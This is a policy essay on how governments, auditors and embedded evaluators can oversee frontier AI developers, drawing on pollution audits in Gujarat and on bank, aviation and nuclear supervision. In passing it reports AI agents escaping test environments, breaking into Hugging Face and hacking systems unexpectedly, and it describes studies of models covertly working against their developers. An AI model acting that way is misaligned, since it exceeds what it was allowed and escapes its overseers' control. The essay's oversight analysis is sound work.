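The Accord follows similar pledges that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those pledges. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would also have scored badly, and the public could not have distinguished it from one that had done nothing.

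At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in those frameworks. Most leading American developers published one. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and missed its own date for a final version. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, including some that had joined after Seoul, so several of the original signatories had not published one.

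In the Seoul commitments, companies also promised to be open about how they were carrying them out. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation only weeks later. Sixty British legislators accused the company of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and no official had the job of deciding who was right.

Anthropic voluntarily made the most demanding promise. In 2023 it said it would pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and its new policy no longer requires a pause if the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A pause hurts a company far more when its competitors would carry on, so the promise was much harder to keep by 2026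 than in 2023. Anthropic announced the change openly, needed nobody's permission, and faced no penalty except public criticism.

Companies have mostly kept the promises that require little of them and that outsiders can check, such as publishing a document. They have a weaker record on the promise to stop, the one a regulator would most want to rely on. Still, the Seoul frameworks were useful to legislators in California and New York, who later made similar documents compulsory.

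### Dialogue and its critics

Clayton wants "candid and comprehensive" conversation between government and industry, so that officials stay informed without holding back development. Events in 2026 give this some support. At least six companies volunteered information about Fable within a day, and Anthropic trained a new safeguard in less than three weeks. GPT-5.6 reached the public after a short delay. A statute passed in 2024 might not have mentioned AI agents, but the Accord covers models that unexpectedly hack systems because the signatories had just seen it happen.

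Self-policing also leaves the work to developers, who know more about their systems than officials do. They can examine their own logs and change their own training, which officials mostly cannot do. But in November the government still had not announced a plan for checking their work.

Critics object first to the secrecy of the White House's testing framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House in September to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while others build without knowing what it contains. A company that has read the thresholds can design and time a model around them, while a start-up may learn of them only when an official contacts it. The preview largely left out smaller and open-source developers, although Fortune (2026) reported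 that some smaller companies attended the August meeting. The government has a good reason to keep its hacking tests classified, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train models to pass, but that reason does not apply to the procedure, the deadlines or the grounds for refusing a launch.

Another objection is that requests can be arbitrary. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set, but the government had not published that bar. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, thought the response went far beyond what the research justified. Sacks defended the action against Fable but warned two weeks later that restricting access to advanced models risked undermining the president's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*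 (2026). Developers could not easily have predicted either intervention from the executive order.

Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Such a process would also help officials, because developers have a reason to report less when they cannot predict how officials will react to a reported weakness. Amazon's report led to the shutdown of a product in which Amazon had a stake, and the next company to find a flaw in its own model may hesitate to tell the White House.

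Finally, none of these arrangements binds the present administration or the next. A president can revoke an executive order at any time. Trump removed mandatory reporting requirements he had inherited, as the think tank CEPA noted, and his officials later began to consider new ones. A company's next chief executive could likewise decide that a moral obligation bound only the predecessor who signed it. Bills in Congress could give approval or auditing a firmer legal basis, but until one passes, an official who inherits the Accord will have to persuade the companies again.

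## Can outside auditors and embedded evaluators see on the regulator's behalf?

The signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require independent audits every year from 2028. If outside assessors could examine developers thoroughly and share their findings with the regulator, it could stay well informed with a fairly small staff. Whether officials can rely on these assessors depends on who chooses them, who pays them, and who receives their findings.

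### Three designs

A developer can hire an auditor, much as companies do for their accounts, or the state can approve several private bodies and let each developer choose one. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with continuing access to its models and staff.

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who hears the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | Management or a committee of the board |
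| State-approved private body | The developer, from those the state has approved | The developer | The developer, and the state when it reviews the body's approval |
| Embedded evaluator, under the arrangements of late 2026 | The developer | The developer or the evaluator's own funders | The developer, then the public after redactions |

If a hired auditor discovered that a developer's monitoring had missed several agents trying to escape from a test, the auditor would tell the company. Under the Accord, the same finding would go to a committee of independent directors, who could press management to fix the monitoring. In either case, no official would hear of it unless the company volunteered it or a law required someone to report it.

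A state-approved body could refuse to certify the developer, and officials would notice the refusal if the law made certification compulsory. An embedded evaluator could publish the finding, but officials would then read it when everyone else did, perhaps months later and without some of the evidence.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

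The system had formal safeguards. The board had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type. Many auditors were evidently reporting some measurements they had not taken.

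Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. Over two years they made four changes for this group:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant had to accept the one it got.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
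- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves. The researchers call the repeat visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

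At the plants that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which was less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously clean result. Under the new system the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%.

The researchers measured pollution in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. Auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below what the backchecks found. Auditors under the new system reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher relative to the backchecks, closing 50% to 70% of the gap.

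But a separate survey about six months after the last audits found that actual emissions had fallen by an average of 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new system, compared with the others. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

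Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, although they have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because better pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and backchecks alone would be weak if plants could still choose auditors known to be lenient. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

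### What AI audits share with Gujarat

Current AI audits look more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. Developers choose their assessors, often pay them, and can decide whether to invite them back. No scheme yet pays auditors from a common pool or rewards them for accuracy, and nobody routinely repeats a sample of their work.

The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 bill would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. A register would help officials find out who is doing audits and exclude the worst offenders. But Gujarat already certified its auditors and could strike them off, and they still falsely reported compliance in almost a third of audits.

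The European Commission's power to appoint outside experts to test a model comes closer to the reformed system, because the regulator chooses the assessor and receives the results directly. This power would work like a backcheck only if the Commission used it regularly.

Measurements are also harder to repeat for AI than for pollution. Gujarat's auditors and the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants with the same standard procedures, but AI evaluators have few such procedures. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the field had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI well, and that each step towards multi-agent systems adds more sources of variation. Two honest teams using different tests can reach different results, as the British and American institutes did with o1.

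A government laboratory could avoid part of this problem by keeping a copy of the model that an auditor tested and rerunning the auditor's tests. That would expose invented or careless results, but it would not show whether the tests measured the right thing. It would also do little to help judge, for example, whether training had encouraged a model to deceive.

Gujarat's board also punished violations fairly often. Honest audits reduced pollution because plant operators expected a bad report to lead to punishment. An accurate report on a developer's safeguards may change little if it goes to a body that has never imposed a penalty.

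### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments license private companies to act as regulators, a system they call a regulatory market. The government sets the outcome, such as a limit on how much AI models may add to the risk of a biological attack. Licensed providers work out which tests and safeguards would achieve it. Each developer chooses a provider, pays it, and must meet its requirements.

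Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives two reasons for this division of work. Governments cannot write detailed technical rules for AI, because developers hold most of the knowledge and there is little settled science on how to test a model. Governments have therefore left developers and industry standards bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, which she thinks the public should decide. Under her proposal, elected governments would set the level of risk, and providers would compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting it.

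In one of her examples, a government could require self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers, and a provider could decide whether to achieve this through road trials, simulations or limits on where the cars may go. If a provider found a cheaper test that worked as well, it could win customers. Officials would not have to rewrite the rules each time the technology changed.

The obvious objection is that developers will choose the most lenient provider, which gives providers a reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues observed this incentive among Gujarat's auditors. They also cite research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Providers that audit AI would be particularly exposed because there are so few frontier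 developers. A provider with three customers might lose a third of its income if its strictness drove one away.

Hadfield replies that providers would have to keep showing the government that their methods achieve the required outcome. A lenient provider would lose its licence, and with it all its customers. This is a good answer for self-driving cars, because accidents are common enough for officials to compare providers within a year or two.

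It is a weaker answer for rare catastrophes. Suppose a lenient provider oversees four models, each with a 1% chance a year of contributing to a catastrophe, when proper safeguards would have cut that chance to 0.1%. On average, the provider would go 25 years before its first catastrophe. Until then, its record would look as good as a strict competitor's.

Backchecks could reveal leniency much sooner. If 29% of a provider's test results were false, as in Gujarat, and a government laboratory repeated four of them at random each year, the chance of catching at least one false result in a year would be:

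1 − 0.71⁴ ≈ 75%

This assumes that repeating a test always exposes a false result. Even so, it suggests that licensing by outcome needs a public body that can check the providers' tests, so a government would still need technical staff under a regulatory market.

Hadfield would also require developers to register their most advanced models with the government and disclose, in confidence, how they trained and tested them. This registry would give officials some information that does not come through the providers.

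California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025, resembled a regulatory market. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Such legal protection gives developers a reason to seek voluntary certification. It also gives them more reason to choose a lenient certifier, because a lenient body's certificate would help in court as much as a strict body's, unless the attorney general withdrew the lenient body's approval.

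### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

Interest in embedded evaluators grew after the break-in at Hugging Face. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. One person told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with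 some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors published them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but the public learns about the flaw later.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. The fee for one assessment may matter little to a company of Accenture's size, but a critical report could damage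 its wider partnership with Anthropic.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with the nonprofit METR. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

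UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system of evaluators in which only METR is in the top tier. Bottom-tier evaluators, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Middle-tier evaluators see more and can publish without permission. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can ask for redactions of certain categories of material, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

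On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. In it, METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

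For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds much broader than the categories reported in October, though the assessment may have had separate terms. Outsiders had to take METR's word for much of the reasoning, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The report could still help a regulator with legal powers decide what to ask for, because METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. If the missing evidence was relevant to Anthropic's duties under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office could ask the company for it.

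Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But bank inspectors work for the state and can report directly to officials with power over the bank, while METR works for itself and has influence mainly through what it can publish.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; METR; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. Apollo Research explains the terms of its agreement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce explains the terms of its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

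| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, and chooses which staff Apollo can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success); a second study of monitoring is planned | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
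| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception; six weeks from early December | OpenAI approves the staff; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce wrote that its access did not meet that standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors could examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors had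 themselves published most of the terms the article objected to.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to plan a broader assessment for early 2027. OpenAI gave the embedded assessors material that outside testers seldom see, including unreleased models, records of training runs and the raw reasoning that models write before they answer.

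The restrictions on talking to staff may be the most damaging. If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so the employee could not raise a concern discreetly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, added that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems informally. OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to people it had not yet approved.

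Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or rumour being published as a finding. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

In October, while OpenAI was still negotiating these contracts, it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, frightened employees will tell an evaluator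 less than the contract allows.

Transluce's full findings, including those on unreleased models, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the published terms provides for sharing them with a regulator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement, over what he described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A court could order OpenAI to produce evidence the company is free to withhold from its assessors.

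### Are there enough independent assessors?

Some of these assessors have little financial reason to please the developers. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI is covering its computing costs. Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Goodfire's position is more awkward. According to a report that Mowshowitz relays, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down.

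Auditors with independent funding still depend on developers for access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

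That admission shows why a central pool like Gujarat's would not be enough for AI. Gujarat's auditors had depended on the plants for payment, but METR depends on OpenAI for future access. Public funding would not remove that dependence unless a law also guaranteed access.

There are also too few assessors. METR is working inside Anthropic, has agreed to assess OpenAI, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and was looking into Anthropic's own incidents in October. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make the shortage worse. Placing a team of six at each of the Accord's six signatories would require 36 people who understand frontier training and have no stake in any developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators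 who hold equity in the company they assess, which is sensible but probably excludes many of the people who know these systems best.

Assessors are struggling with the volume of material. The team at OpenAI had so many records to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Larger accounting and consulting firms could supply more people, but they are more likely to have other business with developers and may lack the specialist knowledge.

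A British parliamentary committee has proposed a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification of developers' safety claims and delay or prohibit a release, according to SCL, the Society for Computers and Law. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give "meaningful access" to evaluators, who now have no legal right to it. Evaluators would then no longer have to fear being shut out after a critical report, particularly if the regulator also chose them and received their findings in full. The regulator would still need its own technical staff to recognise a poor evaluation, a job the engineering colleges did for Gujarat's pollution board.

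## What do banking, aviation and nuclear power show about supervising firms that know more?

A government could supervise frontier developers by sending in its own officials instead of relying on outside assessors. These officials would have wide access to information and the freedom to decide how to respond to what they find. American governments have supervised banks this way since the early 1800s, and Peter Wills's law article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) argues for extending the practice to frontier AI.

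### Wills's case for supervision

As Wills explains in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, supervision combines powers to gather information with discretion over how to act on it. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level without opening a formal investigation. If something worries them, they can give informal advice, require a change, delay a launch or begin enforcement. The European Commission can obtain much of the same information under the AI Act, but only through more formal steps.

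Wills accepts that this much discretion is dangerous. His article argues that governments should use supervision only if:

- no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim;
- the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion;
- supervision could actually achieve it.

He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. Detailed rules would soon be out of date, and many of the most serious risks are still speculative, so strict rules might hold back useful products for no benefit. Supervisors could watch those risks, build expertise, and intervene only if the evidence became more worrying.

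The scheme would start with a law prohibiting certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors would ask for more information wherever something looked wrong. At first, supervisors might mainly pass good practice from one developer to another. If they learned that agents at one company had escaped through a badly configured test environment, they could ask the other companies to check theirs that week, without writing a rule.

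Supervisors would also hear about new capabilities before the public, and see how developers use their models internally. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a model, require changes to it or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that builds on Wills's work, quotes him as also wanting a power to "undo" a deployment. Undoing a deployment is practical while a developer runs the model on its own servers, but not once people have downloaded the weights.

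Wills concedes several dangers. Supervisors might make arbitrary decisions, or defer to an industry that pays far better than the government. Companies might not know how to comply. The supervisors' responsibilities could grow until they lost focus on the most serious risks, and their files would attract hackers. He believes careful design and hiring can limit these problems.

Other proposals also support supervision. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) suggests that the law could begin with broad principles, such as keeping risks to an acceptable level, as long as regulators watch closely how developers apply them. It adds that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. Supervision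 suits such a law because an official assigned to a company can examine its security and its unreleased models as well as its products.

The weakest part of Wills's argument is his third condition, that supervision could work. He notes that governments already supervise industries that know more than they do, including nuclear power and aviation, but the record of those industries is mixed.

### Why banks have supervisors as well as rules

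Nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains that banking rules therefore rely on substitutes, above all capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Banks then adapt to the substitute. Early international rules required capital for promises to lend for more than a year, but not for promises of a year or less, so many banks offered credit for just under a year. They complied with the rule but took more risk than its drafters had intended, and it was officials inside the banks who noticed.

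Rules for frontier AI depend on substitutes too, such as training compute and test scores. A developer could train a model to do well on a test named in the law without making the model safer. A supervisor who could read the training records might spot this.

Bank supervisors also needed sanctions they could realistically use. In the nineteenth century, the federal official in charge of national banks could close a bank that broke the law, but had few milder options. Closing a bank over a modest fault would have deprived local businesses of credit, so examiners mostly relied on persuasion. In 1966, Congress let regulators order banks to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it added fines. Tarullo observes that banks fix problems faster when they need approval for a merger. A developer waiting for permission to launch a model would have a similar incentive. A supervisor who could only take models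 off the market would hesitate to act on a small fault, as the bank examiners did.

### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

Regulators pay most attention to the biggest and riskiest banks, so a simple comparison might suggest that supervision causes risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. There are 12 districts, and supervisors in each give extra attention to its largest banks. If two similar banks each have $20 billion in assets, but one is the third largest in its district and the other is the ninth largest in a district with more big banks, the first will get more attention even though it is no riskier.

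Hirtle and colleagues confirmed this from records of how supervisors spent their time. In their early estimates, published on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2016), supervisors spent 15% to 50% more hours on a bank among the five largest in its district than on a bank of similar size outside the top five. The researchers then matched top-five banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The top-five banks had less risky loans and less volatile results, and were less affected by industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

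This supports Wills's hope that supervision can reduce risk without holding an industry back. But the banks were not randomly assigned to districts, and being a leading local bank might make a company more cautious for other reasons. The study also compares more supervision with less in an agency that had been doing the job for decades, so it provides little evidence about what a new agency could achieve in its first few years.

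### What supervisors missed at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), whose customers were mostly start-ups and technology companies, failed in March 2023 after quadrupling in size in a few years. 94% of its deposits had no federal insurance, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. SVB had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022.

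The rules did not require SVB to count these losses against its capital unless it sold the bonds. At the end of 2022 it reported equity of $15 billion, but at market prices the figure was minus $3 billion. Its official capital ratios were still well above the minimum, which is the kind of gap between rules and actual risk that supervisors are there to find.

The Federal Reserve's supervisors had the access to find the problem at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), but did not grasp how serious it was. Tarullo reports that they focused on the bank's process for managing liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back) and much less on whether it could pay them. When SVB's own models produced worrying results, the bank changed the models' assumptions, and the supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly. SVB had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

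An AI supervisor could easily make the same mistake. The LessWrong essay recommends that supervisors start by auditing a developer's risk management process and investigate further only where needed. This would save staff time, but a developer with an impressive safety committee can still have a test environment that leaks. It would be safer for supervisors to repeat a few of the developer's tests from scratch, even when the paperwork looks good.

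Supervisors had found many problems at SVB, and 31 of their findings were still open when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks, according to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, a press summary of the official inquiries. The Federal Reserve started preparing an enforcement action in August 2022 and had not finished it seven months later. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023 and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

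The Federal Reserve (2023) had staff who had not supervised Silicon Valley Bank review what went wrong. They blamed management first, but also concluded that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew. The Federal Reserve admitted that when supervisors did identify weaknesses, they did not do enough to get them fixed. According to the press summary, the inquiries partly blamed a change of culture under Randal Quarles, who formerly led supervision.

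Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, thinks the causes go deeper, because the failings lasted through administrations of both parties. In good times almost nobody asks for stricter supervision, because borrowers want credit now and insurance protects most depositors. When regulators proposed guidance in 2006 to restrain risky lending on commercial property, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans.

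Banks have also outgrown their supervisors. The five largest American bank holding companies had $2.3 trillion in assets in 1999 and $13.2 trillion in 2024. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by only about half between 2001 and 2022, and in October 2025 the Fed announced plans to cut that staff by 30%. Agencies use standard procedures and reviews by senior officials to get their staff to act consistently, but Tarullo argues that this can discourage the independent judgement that makes supervision worthwhile.

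Tarullo admits that the evidence is skewed towards failures. Supervisory records are confidential, so the public mostly learns about supervision when a bank fails, and decisions that seemed reasonable at the time look foolish in hindsight. Nobody publishes reports on the failures that examiners prevented. Broader studies suggest that supervision has made banks safer on the whole, but he doubts that it is effective enough to catch serious weaknesses in banks that comply with the rules.

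The political problem would probably be at least as bad for frontier AI. A supervisor who delayed a popular model would immediately face complaints from its users, the developer's investors and politicians worried about China, but nobody would know if the delay had prevented a disaster.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees do part of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it selected, paid and managed the employees who did this work, and the FAA oversaw the arrangement.

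Boeing had given the aircraft new software, known as MCAS, that pushed its nose down in certain conditions. A faulty reading from a single sensor could set it off. This happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In its final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had considered the result catastrophic. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the agency itself did not. Boeing later made the software more powerful, and the FAA officials who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual did not know about the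 change.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of its employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These employees had the technical knowledge that the regulator lacked, but their careers depended on Boeing.

The FAA's own decisions made matters worse. According to the report, FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. As at SVB, officials had identified a serious danger and given the company time to fix it.

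The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report. The FAA had used company employees in this way for decades, and very few passengers died on American airlines in the 2010s, so the crashes do not prove that delegation always fails. When Congress changed the law in December 2020, it kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf.

Delegation works best for familiar parts, where the regulator knows from experience what can go wrong and can notice an odd result. MCAS was new to the 737, so it was a poor choice for delegation. By that standard, a regulator of frontier AI could safely delegate little to developers' own staff. It might let them certify routine matters, such as whether employees use secure passwords, and judge new capabilities and training methods itself.

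### Nuclear inspectors and the industry's own police

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant site. They have offices there and can go almost anywhere on the site without warning. They watch the control room, follow repairs and talk to workers every day, but they are employed by the NRC and report to it. The NRC moves them to another site after some years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

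Resident inspectors can still miss a serious fault if they don't look in the right place or don't understand what they see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had developed over years, with inspectors on site the whole time.

The LessWrong essay argues that AI supervisors don't need to work in developers' offices. An inspector has to be at a nuclear plant to see a leaking pipe, but can examine most of a bank's records remotely, and AI is more like banking in this respect. Supervisors should probably still work with a model's weights at the developer's premises, so that there is no second copy to steal. Informal conversation is another reason to be on site. At OpenAI, outside assessors may speak freely only to approved staff,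 and a supervisor who worked near the engineers might learn more from talking with them than from sending written questions.

American nuclear companies also inspect one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, describes how it worked. Its teams, which included experienced staff borrowed from other companies, visited each plant regularly and graded it. The institute kept the grades from the public but revealed them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where those with the worst plants had to face their peers. The grades also affected what companies paid for insurance.

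The title of the book explains why companies put up with this. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them and perhaps close the whole industry. A well-run company therefore had a strong interest in how the worst-run one behaved. It could also share what it knew with little risk of helping a competitor, because most electricity companies had regional monopolies and did not compete for customers.

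Peer pressure worked less well without the state behind it. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then renewed its criticism, and the company's top executives left. Rees concludes that the institute depended on the NRC's power to punish, even though the companies' staff often respected the institute's inspectors more than the NRC's. In Helmke and Levitsky's terms, the institute was an informal arrangement that complemented the law.

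Frontier developers suffer to some extent for each other's failures. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials questioned Anthropic as well, and the White House Accord covered six companies. But these companies compete for the same customers and engineers, and an accident at one might send business to the others. They would also be reluctant to let a competitor's staff inspect their training methods. They could more easily share information about failures, such as how an agent got out of a test environment, because this reveals fewer commercial secrets.

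### When inspectors choose where to go

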